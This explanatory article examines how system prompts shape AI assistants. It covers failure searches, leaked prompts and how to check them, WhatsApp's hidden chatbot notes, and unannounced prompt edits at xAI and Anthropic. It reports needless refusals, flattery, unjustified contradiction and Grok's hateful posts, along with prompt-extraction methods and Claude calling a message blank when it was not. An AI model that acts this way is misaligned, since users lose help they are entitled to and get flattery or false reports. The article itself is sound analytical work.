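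Their tool, SURF, needs only the model's replies. The tester describes a failure in words, for instance contradicting a user who is right. SURF starts from a list of attributes that a question can have, such as being in Russian or asking for a yes or no. The attributes came from the training questions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developer, Ai2, has released the data. The search then runs in rounds:

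1. One model writes about 360 questions, each combining up to five attributes.
2. The model under test answers them.
3. A third model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails.
4. SURF keeps the questions with the highest scores and uses them to choose attributes for the next round.

The weight of an attribute a is the sum of the scores s of the kept questions that have it:

w(a) = Σ sⱼ, over the kept questions j that contain a

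An attribute that appears in two kept questions with scores of 90 and 70 has a weight of 160. One that appears in a single question with a score of 80 has a weight of 80, so SURF is half as likely to pick it. Over several rounds, the questions concentrate on whatever triggers the failure. Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 of these searches at once for up to 20 rounds.

Without a system prompt, the searches found failures in every model tested. For Haiku 4.5, 52% of the 75 final questions in the search for unjustified contradictions produced one, as did all 75 in the search for needless refusals. The figures were 39% and 100% for Sonnet 4.5, but only 9% and 1% for Opus 4.5. However, Opus 4.5 was more likely than Haiku 4.5 to concentrate on the task and overlook the user's distress (39% against 12%). SURF selected these questions for causing failures, so the rates don't measure how often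 the failures occur in everyday use.

To check that the failures were not flukes, Murray and colleagues took the 45 best questions from each search, reworded each one 20 times and sampled 100 replies to every version, for a total of 90,000 replies per search. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, only slightly below the rate for the original wording.

They then repeated the searches and the rewording test on Claude models with Anthropic's published system prompts. The prompts made the search succeed much less often and the failures recur much less reliably, but did not eliminate the failures. The paper's text does not quantify the reduction. SURF searched again with the prompt in place, so it could look for questions that still caused failures. This made it a demanding test of the remaining failures, but the two conditions did not use the same questions, whereas a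 strict prompt swap would.

The cause of the reduction is less clear. The prompts describe at length how Claude should behave, which may counteract the habits directly, but almost any added text may help. Tülu 3 had learned to reject true statements about inventions when a question followed a certain pattern. For example, it would deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues found that putting sample conversations before such questions lowered the rate of false denials. This happened even when the assistant in the samples rejected a false claim about an invention, which might seem likely to encourage the habit. They attribute the drop to the model having learned the habit on short, standalone questions, which a longer context does not resemble.

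A drug trial deals with a similar problem by giving one group a placebo. For a system prompt, the placebo would be a neutral text of the same length, here called filler. The prompt effect then splits into two parts:

B(m, s) − B(m, none) = [B(m, s) − B(m, filler)] + [B(m, filler) − B(m, none)]

The first bracket is the effect of what the prompt tells the model, and the second is the effect of having any text there. The comparisons of Claude with and without its prompt measure only the sum of the two. In Anthropic's self-harm conversations, the second effect is probably small, since several messages already give the model plenty of context. For single questions, like the arithmetic questions that Haiku 4.5 got wrong, it could be most of the total.

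Murray and colleagues also measured an effect of training directly, which outsiders rarely can. Tülu 3's data includes about 11,000 examples that teach the model to push back. In around 250 of them, the assistant rejects false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. When the researchers trained the model on fewer of these 250 examples, or added examples of the assistant accepting true claims, it denied fewer true claims. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. The versions differed in a known part of the data, so the results show the effect of that part. Two releases of Claude or GPT differ in far more ways, most of them unknown to outsiders, and comparing them can show only the combined effect.

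### When the users change along with the prompt

Companies often change several things at once in real products, which makes it hard to tell what a prompt did. A trial of an AI agent for career planning illustrates this difficulty. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) analyzed 17,930 turns of conversation with the agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent guided young adults through four days of reflection on their careers, while a comparison group answered nearly the same questions in a written survey.

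The trial ran twice, first with 165 students. For the second study, the researchers revised the system prompt and recruited 277 people from across the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Any difference in the agent's behavior between the two studies could therefore come from the new prompt or the new participants, who may have written longer messages or been less sure of their plans.

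The problem is easy to see if B also includes the people who use the agent. Call the first group Q₁ and the second Q₂, with the prompts s₁ and s₂. The difference between the studies is then the sum of two effects:

B(m, s₂, Q₂) − B(m, s₁, Q₁) = [B(m, s₂, Q₂) − B(m, s₁, Q₂)] + [B(m, s₁, Q₂) − B(m, s₁, Q₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new prompt, and the second is the effect of the new participants. Both contain B(m, s₁, Q₂), the agent's behavior toward the second group under the old prompt, for which the trial has no data. The researchers could have separated the two effects by randomly assigning half of the second group's agent users to the old prompt.

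The results that stayed the same across the studies are easier to interpret. Under both prompts, the agent followed easily checked rules, such as a limit on the length of its replies, but ignored rules about its manner. The prompt told it not to flatter participants and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. These failures persisted when both the wording and the audience changed, which suggests that they come largely from GPT-4o's training, though the two prompts may have shared some unhelpful wording.

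These failures also don't show that the instruction about flattery had no effect. The agent praised people in half of all turns, which is a value of B(m, s), but the trial did not test the agent without that instruction. It might then have praised people in 80% of its turns, in which case the instruction had a large effect even though the agent disobeyed it half of the time. Perfect obedience wouldn't prove that the prompt had an effect either, because the model might have behaved that way anyway.

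The trial randomly assigned people to the agent or the survey, so it can show the effect of the whole agent, including its model, prompt and conversational form, but not the effect of the prompt alone. In the second study, people who had talked to the agent ended slightly less committed to a career and slightly more doubtful than those who had filled in the survey. The people the agent pressed most often to decide were the most doubtful. Nepal and colleagues think this pressure is the most likely explanation, but note that the link is only observational. The agent repeated its demand when someone hesitated, so it would have put more pressure on people who were already in doubt. To test whether the pressure caused the doubt, researchers could randomly assign people to two prompts that differ only in how hard the agent should press.

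### From the API to the app

Both the Times and Murray and colleagues ran their tests through APIs, while most people use an app. An outsider can paste a published prompt into an API request, but this recreates only part of what the app sends. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts*, for example, contains only what the company calls the "core system prompt", and whatever else the app adds to the context could strengthen or weaken that prompt's effect.

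Anthropic has revised the Haiku 4.5 prompt several times, most recently on November 9, 2026, so a test result holds only for the version used. In the January 18, 2026 version, Anthropic marked the passages it had changed with asterisks that are not part of the prompt. A tester who copies them gives the model a prompt with emphasis that the app's prompt did not have. Any asterisks in the other versions are part of the prompt.

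The model answering in the app can also differ from the one tested through the API. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1 in one of Anthropic's products, Claude Opus 4.8 may answer instead. The app's rate for that kind of request then reflects both models, and testing Fable 5.1 alone through the API will not reproduce it.

A tester can avoid these differences by asking the app itself the questions. This measures how often users encounter a behavior with every hidden block and safeguard in place. But an outsider cannot turn off the app's prompt, so they cannot measure B(m, none) and subtract it.

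## Leaked prompts and how far to trust them

Outsiders can read most AI assistants' system prompts only when they leak. The first leak to attract wide attention involved the chatbot that Microsoft launched in its Bing search engine in February 2023. The day after the launch, a Stanford student named Kevin Liu posted a list of rules he had got the chatbot to recite. They included its code name, Sydney, and an instruction not to disclose that name. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, separately obtained nearly the same text, and Microsoft then confirmed that the rules were genuine.

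Most later leaks have had no such confirmation. Volunteers collect them in public GitHub repositories. One collection, CL4R1T4S, belongs to Pliny the Liberator, a hacker known for getting models to break their rules. Another, system_prompts_leaks, also stores copies of the prompts that Anthropic publishes. Some analysts use these collections as reference works. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares the prompts of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and links to system_prompts_leaks for the text, although Anthropic has its own page for Fable 5.1.

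### How to check a leak

A leaked prompt often begins as a reply from the model, which may invent, paraphrase or omit lines. One check is to extract the prompt again in new conversations and see whether the text matches. If a model were making up the prompt and had a 90% chance at each token of repeating the choice it made last time, it would reproduce a 100-token passage exactly about once in 38,000 attempts (0.9 to the power of 100). A model copying from its context can do so nearly every time, so exact repetition is good evidence that the text has a fixed source.

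That source may not be the current prompt, though. Leaked prompts have been on the web since 2023, and developers train models on web text, so a model could have memorized an older assistant's prompt. Repetition also may not reveal omissions, because a model that skips a section once may skip it every time.

A second check is whether people working separately got the same text, as Liu and von Hagen did. Matching files in two collections may both come from one social media post, in which case the match is no further evidence that the text is authentic.

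The best check is to compare the leak with text the company has published, but few companies publish any. Otherwise, a tester can check whether a peculiar detail from the leak appears in the assistant's replies. The axolotl that Fable 5.1 offered Willison in place of Sonic was such a detail, though that prompt was public.

Asking the model to confirm or deny a line is much less useful. *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how Pliny hid the sentence "I like turtles" in a message to Claude. Claude replied twice that the message was blank. When Pliny asked it to guess which animal he liked, it answered "turtle".

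A leak shows at most what one session contained on one day. Companies can edit a prompt at any time, so even an accurate copy can go out of date.

### What 407 prompts contain

The largest study of leaked prompts is *Configuration, Not Conscience*, by Constantinos Patsakis, Vasilios Argyropoulos and Efthymios Alepis. They gathered four GitHub collections between June 17 and July 11, 2026, and merged them into a set of 407 files from 62 companies. The set includes 155 prompts for chat assistants, 108 for coding agents, and 99 that are fragments or have narrow uses, such as the instructions for a voice mode. Only 31 files are official, all from Anthropic's archive, and Patsakis and colleagues could not verify the other 376.

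A search for near-duplicates among files from the same company found 29 groups, covering 66 files. Agreement between collections was treated as evidence that a copy is accurate. The remaining 341 files (84% of the total) had no second copy to compare with.

To find out what the prompts are about, the researchers split them into paragraphs and had a program assign each paragraph to the category whose keywords it matched best. These are the shares of all the words it classified:

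| Category | Share of words |
|---|---|
| Tools and procedures | 58.0% |
| Format and style | 12.4% |
| Memory and context | 7.4% |
| Safety policy | 5.4% |
| Identity and persona | 2.9% |
| Legal matters and copyright | 2.1% |
| Defenses against instructions hidden in documents | 0.2% |
| Other | 11.7% |

The program makes a lot of mistakes. In a test on 48 paragraphs, six from each category, it labeled 35 (73%) correctly. It was right for four of the six paragraphs it labeled as tools, and for four of the six it labeled as safety. With so few examples, the true precision in either category could be about 30% to 90%. A second program supplied the correct answers, and no person independently checked them.

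Still, the ranking can hold even if many of the labels are wrong. If a third of the words labeled as tools were really about safety, tools would fall to about 39% of the total and safety would rise to about 25%. Tools would remain the largest category, but would no longer be eleven times as large as safety. The program also counts a paragraph that covers both subjects entirely under one of them, so a safety warning in the middle of a tool's instructions may not be counted as safety.

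Patsakis and colleagues also counted lines with emphatic wording, such as "CRITICAL", "NEVER" or "DO NOT". Of 4,725 such lines, 639 were about using tools, 478 were about editing files and code safely, and only 56 were about harmful content. The count misses any safety rule written without emphatic wording, and nearly half of the emphatic lines fit none of the study's nine categories.

Many prompts include an instruction to keep the prompt secret. In a smaller set of 95 prompts, chosen to cover every company, 35 of the 62 companies used at least one defense against misuse of the prompt, and most of those relied only on secrecy. Since nearly all of these prompts were leaked, the instruction evidently did not work very well.

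### Published and leaked copies of the same prompt

For five Claude models, the researchers had both a published prompt and a leaked one. They measured how much of the published text also appears in the leak by breaking each text into overlapping sequences of five words. If P is the set of sequences in the published prompt and L is the set in the leaked one:

containment = |P ∩ L| / |P|

The vertical bars mean the number of sequences in a set. "Claude keeps its answers short and plain" contains three sequences of five words. Changing "answers" to "replies" breaks all three, so a few small edits can lower containment a lot. The more common Jaccard measure divides by the number of sequences found in either text. It would be low here even if the leak contained the whole published prompt, because the leaks are so long.

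| Model | Containment | Words in leaked prompt | Words in published prompt | Leaked ÷ published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 94% | 24,784 | 3,344 | 7.4 |
| Fable 5 | 88% | 17,501 | 2,677 | 6.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 86% | 14,190 | 2,819 | 5.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 76% | 21,177 | 3,678 | 5.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 23,425 | 2,882 | 8.1 |
| Average | 76% | 20,215 | 3,080 | 6.6 |

In four of the pairs, the leak contains most of the published text. The 12% missing from the Fable 5 leak could be a single passage of about 320 words or about 64 scattered changes of one word each. The low figure for Sonnet 4.6 is unexplained. Its leaked copy may come from a different date or app version, or someone may have reworded it.

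High containment is good evidence that a leak includes the published prompt, but it does little to confirm the other 17,000 words, because a forger could start with the published text and add to it. The small differences from the published text count slightly against that kind of forgery, since pasting the text in unchanged would have given 100% containment. There are better reasons to believe that the extra material exists, though its exact wording remains uncertain. Anthropic says that some chats use versions it does not publish, and its apps need tool definitions in the context for the tools to work.

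The leaked prompts contain more safety text than the published ones, although it takes up a smaller share of each prompt. Multiplying the average shares by the average lengths gives roughly 1,800 words on safety in a leaked prompt and 1,060 in a published one. The average share of safety text is still lower in the leaked prompts, at 8.9% compared with 34.5%, because they have about 11,600 words on tools, up from about 530. That raises the share on tools from 17.1% to 57.2%. The smaller share of safety text therefore doesn't show that Anthropic publishes its safety rules while hiding a product designed with less concern for safety.

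Part of the difference in length between published and leaked prompts comes from what counts as the system prompt. Anthropic publishes the core prompt, whereas a leak often includes tool definitions and other blocks from the same context.

### Why leaked histories change so much

The collections also contain successive prompts for the same product, which readers may take as a history of edits. Patsakis and colleagues compared a series of leaked Claude prompts with the official record. They measured turnover, the number of words added plus the number removed between consecutive versions, so a replaced word counts twice.

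Anthropic's published prompts had an average turnover of 1,319 words per step for the Sonnet models, over 12 releases, and 1,424 for the Opus models, over nine. The leaked series averaged 15,049, more than ten times as much. The leaked prompts grew by an average of only 2,878 words per step, so most of the turnover was existing text being replaced.

Length accounts for much of the gap. If a leaked file is six or seven times as long as a published one, and Anthropic edits all the text at the same rate, turnover should be six or seven times as high. Tool instructions may also change faster than rules of conduct, because companies keep adding features.

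The rest probably comes from the way people capture prompts. Suppose a product has a core prompt of 3,000 words, a search block of 6,000 and a file-creation block of 8,000. One person captures the prompt with only search switched on, and another later does so with only file creation on. Between the two copies, 6,000 words seem to have been removed and 8,000 added, a turnover of 14,000 words, although the company has not edited anything. Moving a passage can have a similar effect, because a word-by-word comparison may count it as both removed and added.

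The largest change in the leaked series, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, is hard to explain otherwise. It removes 9,959 words and adds 16,946. If the leaks were a record of edits, Anthropic would have cut 70% of the Opus 4.6 text in ten weeks. Willison's comparison of the published prompts for the two models shows that the core prompt changed far less than that, though the tool instructions may have changed a lot.

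Patsakis and colleagues treat the leaked series as evidence of how unstable the leaks are, not as a history of the product. The same caution applies to their ChatGPT figure of 9,632 words per step, which they had no official series to compare with.

Comparing a single passage is safer than comparing whole files, because a block missing elsewhere in either file would not affect the result. Breunig compared the section on lists and bullet points in the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 leaks. The older version prohibits bullets in reports and explanations unless someone asks for a list. The newer one allows them wherever they make complicated content clearer, and this looser rule matches the one Anthropic published for Opus 5. Both versions contain the same sentence against using bullet points when declining a task.

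### From the Opus 5 leak to the Fable 5.2 leak

A leaked copy of the Claude Opus 5 prompt appeared on July 24, 2026, the day Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) announced the model. Anthropic published its own version of the prompt with the same date, so outsiders could check the leak almost at once. The opening lines match, and both include a notice that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended under export controls.

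That notice helps test whether a model invented the prompt. All its dates fall after Opus 5's reliable knowledge cutoff, so a model making up a plausible prompt would have been very unlikely to get them right. But the leaker could have copied the notice from Anthropic's page, so a copy shown to predate the page would be stronger evidence.

By November the leaked prompt was out of date. In the version dated November 9, Anthropic describes spoken conversations through the phone app and in cars, and lists Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 among its newest models. Anthropic also added the rules on children's medicines and elections after July. A reader who finds the leaked file in a collection today could easily mistake it for the current prompt.

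The leaks of the Fable models' prompts show that total length can be misleading. 凤凰网's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026) describes a copy of over 275,000 characters that Pliny posted within hours of Fable 5.1's release in September. Anthropic's published text had about 27,000 characters, which Pliny mocked as only 10% of the whole. The leaked copy included memory instructions, search and copyright rules, and the definitions of 46 tools.

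On November 9, the day Fable 5.2 came out, Pliny posted a leaked file of 953,659 characters. The published prompt had 31,881, or about 3% as many. About 196,000 characters of the leak are rules on behavior, memory and safety, 330,000 are definitions of 128 tools, and 428,000 are 44 manuals for tasks such as booking a table by phone or filing an expense claim. 凤凰网 compares the file with a 120,000-character leak for Fable 5 and concludes that the prompt grew almost eightfold in under half a year. But the two leaks cover different material, and the published text grew by less than a fifth between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

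According to the same article, the file also came from Claude Code, whereas the published prompt is for the chat apps, so the 3% figure may come from comparing two different products. The leaked behavioral rules alone are about six times as long as the published text, close to the average ratio Patsakis and colleagues found.

The whole file also probably isn't sent to the model with every request. At four characters per token, it would be about 238,000 tokens and cost more than a dollar per request even at Opus 5's price, before any savings from caching. Products can leave out tool definitions until the model searches for them, and they could do the same with manuals. The file is probably closer to a list of everything the product can load than to the text the model receives for one reply.

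According to 凤凰网, a short passage in the leaked prompt states that Anthropic weakened the model, during training, at optimizing the low-level code that runs on AI chips. The passage also instructs the model to distrust its own judgment on such tasks and consult outside documents. The site infers that the aim is to keep others from using Claude to train their own models. The passage is unconfirmed, but it fits the safeguard for research on language models that the published Opus 5 prompt mentioned until November 9. If the leak is accurate, Anthropic kept some restriction in this area after deleting the mention.

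### The hidden notes on WhatsApp's help pages

In October 2026, Redact, a company whose software deletes people's old posts and messages, found instructions for one of Meta's chatbots without extracting them from a model. The instructions were in the code of WhatsApp's public help pages, in notes that browsers received but did not display. According to *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026), Redact noticed the first notes on October 8, then read all 545 pages linked from the help center and found 102 notes on 80 of them.

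Most of the notes were routine. They clarified words that people confuse, described paid plans or directed questions to the right page. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) mentions one that protected users by telling the chatbot never to suggest entering a false age.

Two of the notes restricted what the chatbot could tell users about regulators or privacy law. The first concerned people who wanted to delete their account but had lost their phone or number. Users can delete a WhatsApp account only from the app on their main phone. According to the visible text, WhatsApp deletes a deactivated account after 30 days and generally deletes an inactive one after 120 days, or 365 in the United States. The hidden note repeated these periods and included the instruction, "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority."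 It also barred the chatbot from suggesting that WhatsApp could delete the account manually.

The second note applied once a user mentioned a lawyer, a lawsuit or a court. From then on, the chatbot was not to cite WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy, discuss the company's liability, or refer to privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, even if the user brought them up. It was to send people with legal questions to a qualified professional.

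A company may have good reasons to stop a support chatbot from interpreting the law, since a wrong answer could harm the user. That would explain much of the second note. It would explain the first less well, because telling people that a regulator exists is not legal advice. WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe already tells users that they can complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission or another data protection authority, a right that the GDPR guarantees.

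WhatsApp told WIRED that the notes were meant for its support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug, which it had fixed. A spokesperson said the company wants its chatbots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". The bug explains why outsiders could see the notes, but not why WhatsApp wrote the instruction about regulators. The notes disappeared from all 80 pages between October 15 and October 18, the day before Redact published its findings.

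The evidence for the wording is much better than for most leaks. The text came from WhatsApp's own servers, and the company acknowledged it. The Internet Archive has a copy of the account page from October 9 with the note and one from October 18 without it. *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* (Rijo, 2026) reproduces the hidden text's label, which contains "LLM", for large language model.

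No one has shown whether the chatbot obeyed the notes. Redact read them but did not test the chatbot's replies. It is also unclear how the notes reached the model. If the chatbot looks up help pages to answer questions, the notes probably entered its context along with the page. In that case they were deployment-time instructions outside the system prompt, and a perfect copy of that prompt would not have revealed them.

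### Configuration and policy

Patsakis and colleagues conclude that leaked prompts are closer to configuration files, which hold a program's settings, than to statements of a company's values. They found that the leaks are full of details that go out of date, such as model names and web addresses, and that 286 of the 407 files contain both requests for brevity and requests for thoroughness. These requests may not contradict each other, but they look more like accumulated fixes than a statement of principle.

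Some of the wording in a company's prompt comes from elsewhere. Half of the five-word sequences in a leaked prompt for Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, also appear in the prompt of another agent, Cline. The sentences identifying the two agents are identical except for the name. It would therefore be a mistake to infer Tencent's values from such a prompt.

The researchers also concede that one sentence can determine policy, which limits what their word counts can establish. A company can ban a subject in ten words, while a tool definition has to spell out every parameter. In the Fable 5.2 leak, the definition of a single tool, which displays small web applications, is 37,794 characters long. The entire published prompt is shorter, even though it includes rules on weapons, self-harm and children.

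Raw word counts can also distort comparisons between companies. Anthropic's files mention harm 6,192 times and OpenAI's 1,042 times, nearly a sixfold difference, but per 10,000 words the figures are 69 and 37, less than a twofold difference. Neither comparison measures which company's assistant is more careful.

The claim also fits some products better than others. Patsakis and colleagues read each file and labeled its general stance as operational, cautious or truth-seeking. Every prompt for a coding agent was operational, but 152 of the 155 prompts for chat assistants were cautious or truth-seeking. Prompts for the assistants most people talk to usually do contain language about values, even where more of the text is about tools.

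How much an instruction affects behavior is a separate question, which the researchers leave open. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 with and without the claude.ai prompt suggest that a modest amount of text can change behavior a great deal. Similarly, a word count of WhatsApp's 102 notes would have correctly shown that they were mostly routine help text, but the sentence about regulators would have barely affected the count.

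## Unannounced changes to prompts

A bug exposed WhatsApp's hidden notes, but most edits to a live prompt leave no such trace outside the company. An unannounced edit is a change to a live system prompt that the company doesn't tell users about at the time. The best-documented cases are three from 2025 involving xAI's Grok and one from April 2026 involving Anthropic's Claude Code. In each, the useful facts are what changed, who could change it, which check failed, who noticed, how long the change lasted and what the company admitted.

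### Grok in February and May 2025

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. About a week later, users asked it who spread the most misinformation on X and had it show its reasoning. According to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Grok replied that it had instructions to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI let users read Grok's prompt at the time, and the line was there.

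Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the edit. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (The Decoder, 2025) adds that reviewers reportedly missed the change before a larger update went live. If both accounts are right, xAI's process was as much at fault as the employee's judgment. xAI did not say when the line went live, but Grok 3 can't have had it for much more than a week.

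Babuschkin took the episode as proof that open prompts work. Outsiders found the line and could quote it exactly, which sped up the correction. But by April 13, Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation, even when The Decoder's reporter rephrased the question. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may have used fine-tuning or some other control instead. Different search results could also explain part of the shift. Babuschkin answered "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about such controls.

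The second case began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, when someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X. The bot started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about a baseball player's salary, HBO's name changes and a picture of a dog. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports xAI's explanation that the edit made Grok give "a specific response on a political topic" and that whoever made it had circumvented the review process. xAI did not name the person. The company evidently required review, but someone with access to the live prompt could bypass it.

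This time the edit was apparent from the replies. Aric Toler, a reporter at the New York Times, documented them the same day, and CNBC and Gizmodo reproduced them. Within two days of the edit, xAI had restored the earlier prompt and then published its explanation. Many of the replies disappeared from X, apparently because the company deleted them.

xAI described the edit but did not quote it, so its wording remains uncertain. Grok was no help, since it told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the claim and told other users that it had instructions to treat the claim as real. One version that it recited included a general order to distrust mainstream narratives. The Decoder thinks such an order could explain why Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust on May 15. That is plausible, but xAI did not say whether the two were connected.

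xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to set up a team that would watch Grok's replies around the clock. The next failure came less than eight weeks later.

### The published line and the restored instructions

In early July 2025, xAI added instructions to Grok's published prompt telling it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Czopek dates the change to the July 4 holiday weekend, while a programmer interviewed in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) dated it to Monday, July 7. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". Two days later, Czopek connected these posts with the new instruction on political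 incorrectness.

xAI then gave a different cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces its account. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated code that runs before a post reaches Grok, and the update restored a set of old instructions that the company had retired. They stayed in use for 16 hours. That puts the end at about 3 p.m. on July 8, or 6 p.m. on the East Coast, which is when Grok began calling its earlier posts an unacceptable error, by Czopek's account.

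xAI says it found the harmful lines through ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking what changed. It blamed three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another had it work out the tone and language of a post and "reflect that in your response". The third was to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines made Grok put an engaging reply ahead of a responsible one and copy whatever hatred was already in the thread.

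Grok had two sets of instructions with similar language about political correctness, one public and one hidden. The public set went live first. If Czopek's date is right, Grok ran with it for about a day before the code update, and the worst posts came only after the update. This supports xAI's explanation, but the published line may still have contributed, because both sets were probably in the context on July 8 and either could have strengthened the other. The Times's prompt swap showed that the published text could change Grok's political answers. xAI gave no rates for its ablations and did not say whether it had tested the old lines without the new one.

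The review xAI had promised in May either did not cover this code or missed the problem. A rule about editing the prompt is of limited use if other software can add text to it. xAI was also slow to stop the bot. It noticed bad replies on the morning of July 8 but left the bot running until about three in the afternoon. Afterward it removed the old code, rebuilt the surrounding system and published a new prompt.

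xAI also stated that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model that powers Grok", in a passage that The Blaze quotes. As a description of what changed on July 7, this is credible. The posts appeared within hours of the update and stopped when xAI took the bot offline, and a change in instructions can work that fast.

The model probably played a part too. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. The model supplied that content, drawing on its training and the posts it was answering, and a model less inclined to make such statements might have refused under the same instructions. xAI said that the lines steered Grok into ignoring "its core values in certain circumstances". On July 9, Musk described Grok as "too compliant to user prompts", and he later complained about the foundation model as well.

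xAI must have used the retired instructions before, apparently without a comparable scandal. If so, something else had changed by July, such as the model, the rest of the prompt or the posts Grok was reading. xAI has not said when it last used the instructions or with which model. It could find out how much the model mattered by running the same threads and old instructions through several versions of Grok.

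### A length limit in Claude Code

Nobody broke any rules in the Claude Code case. In March and April 2026, programmers complained that the product had become forgetful and less capable. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three separate changes were responsible:

| Change | Live in 2026 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
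| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after an hour's idleness | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Only the third of the faults was an edit to the system prompt. It went live after the company had reversed the other two, so it cannot explain the complaints from March. Stella Laurenzo's outside audit of 6,852 session files, summarized by InfoQ (2026), found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first to editing code straight away, and that it reasoned in less depth. Those symptoms fit the first two faults at least as well as the third.

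Anthropic added the limit because Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor. It had two parts: "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and "Keep final responses to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail". Anthropic had acknowledged that the model's wordiness makes it better at hard problems, so it is not surprising that the first part, which has no exception, could hurt the model's work. The company says the harm came from the limit combined with other changes to the prompt.

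The team tested the edit for several weeks and saw no scores fall in its evaluations. The edit went live on April 16, the same day as Opus 4.7, so users could not easily tell the prompt's effect from the new model's. InfoQ says the evaluation suite was too narrow to detect the 3% drop, and notes that Anthropic's staff were using different builds of Claude Code from the public.

A drop of that size is also hard to detect in a single test. If the share of tasks solved fell from 80% to 77%, a tester would need roughly 2,900 tasks under each prompt to have a good chance of detecting it (the calculation is explained below). Running the same tasks under both prompts reduces the number needed, but a coding test with a few hundred tasks could still easily miss the difference.

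While investigating the complaints, Anthropic tested the effect of removing individual lines from the system prompt, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the length limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line in its April 20 release. Anthropic does not give a margin of error or say how many evaluations it ran. If it ran 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). However, the drop appeared in both models on the same evaluation, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Because the line was meant only to save words, removing it was sensible even on moderate evidence.

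Anthropic also now runs a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every edit to Claude Code's prompt, and it continues to remove lines to test their effect. It built tools that make edits easier to review and audit, and it told its developers to restrict model-specific instructions to the model they were written for. Anthropic had written the length limit to correct a habit of Opus 4.7 but had also applied it to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Changes that might make the model less capable now go through a soak period, in which Anthropic monitors the edit before extending it, and a gradual rollout. Anthropic also requires more of its staff to use the public build.

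Better evaluations also matter when a company deletes parts of a prompt. When Anthropic cut over 80% of Claude Code's prompt for its newest models that July, it reported no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It could have said much the same about the length limit before launch. The July result is more reassuring if Anthropic used the broader suite of evaluations.

### Cases from the second half of 2026

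At the end of June 2026, the web developer Thereallo found that Claude Code was quietly altering its own system prompt. When a user connected through certain outside gateways instead of directly to Anthropic, the program could replace the apostrophe in "Today's" with a nearly identical character and the hyphens in the date with slashes. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* explains how these changes encoded information about the gateway. An Anthropic engineer described this as an experiment, begun in March, to detect people reselling access to Claude and to guard against competitors training models on its replies.

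The marker had been in use for about three months. The engineer said a release on July 1 would remove it, and Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*, confirms that Anthropic took it out quickly. Belanger reports that the marker was used to monitor users in China and that Thereallo called it a "serious breach of user trust". Penligent notes that Anthropic had not published a technical account like the one it gave for the April faults. The change of punctuation probably made little difference to the model's replies, but it shows that two copies of a prompt can differ even when they look identical to a reader.

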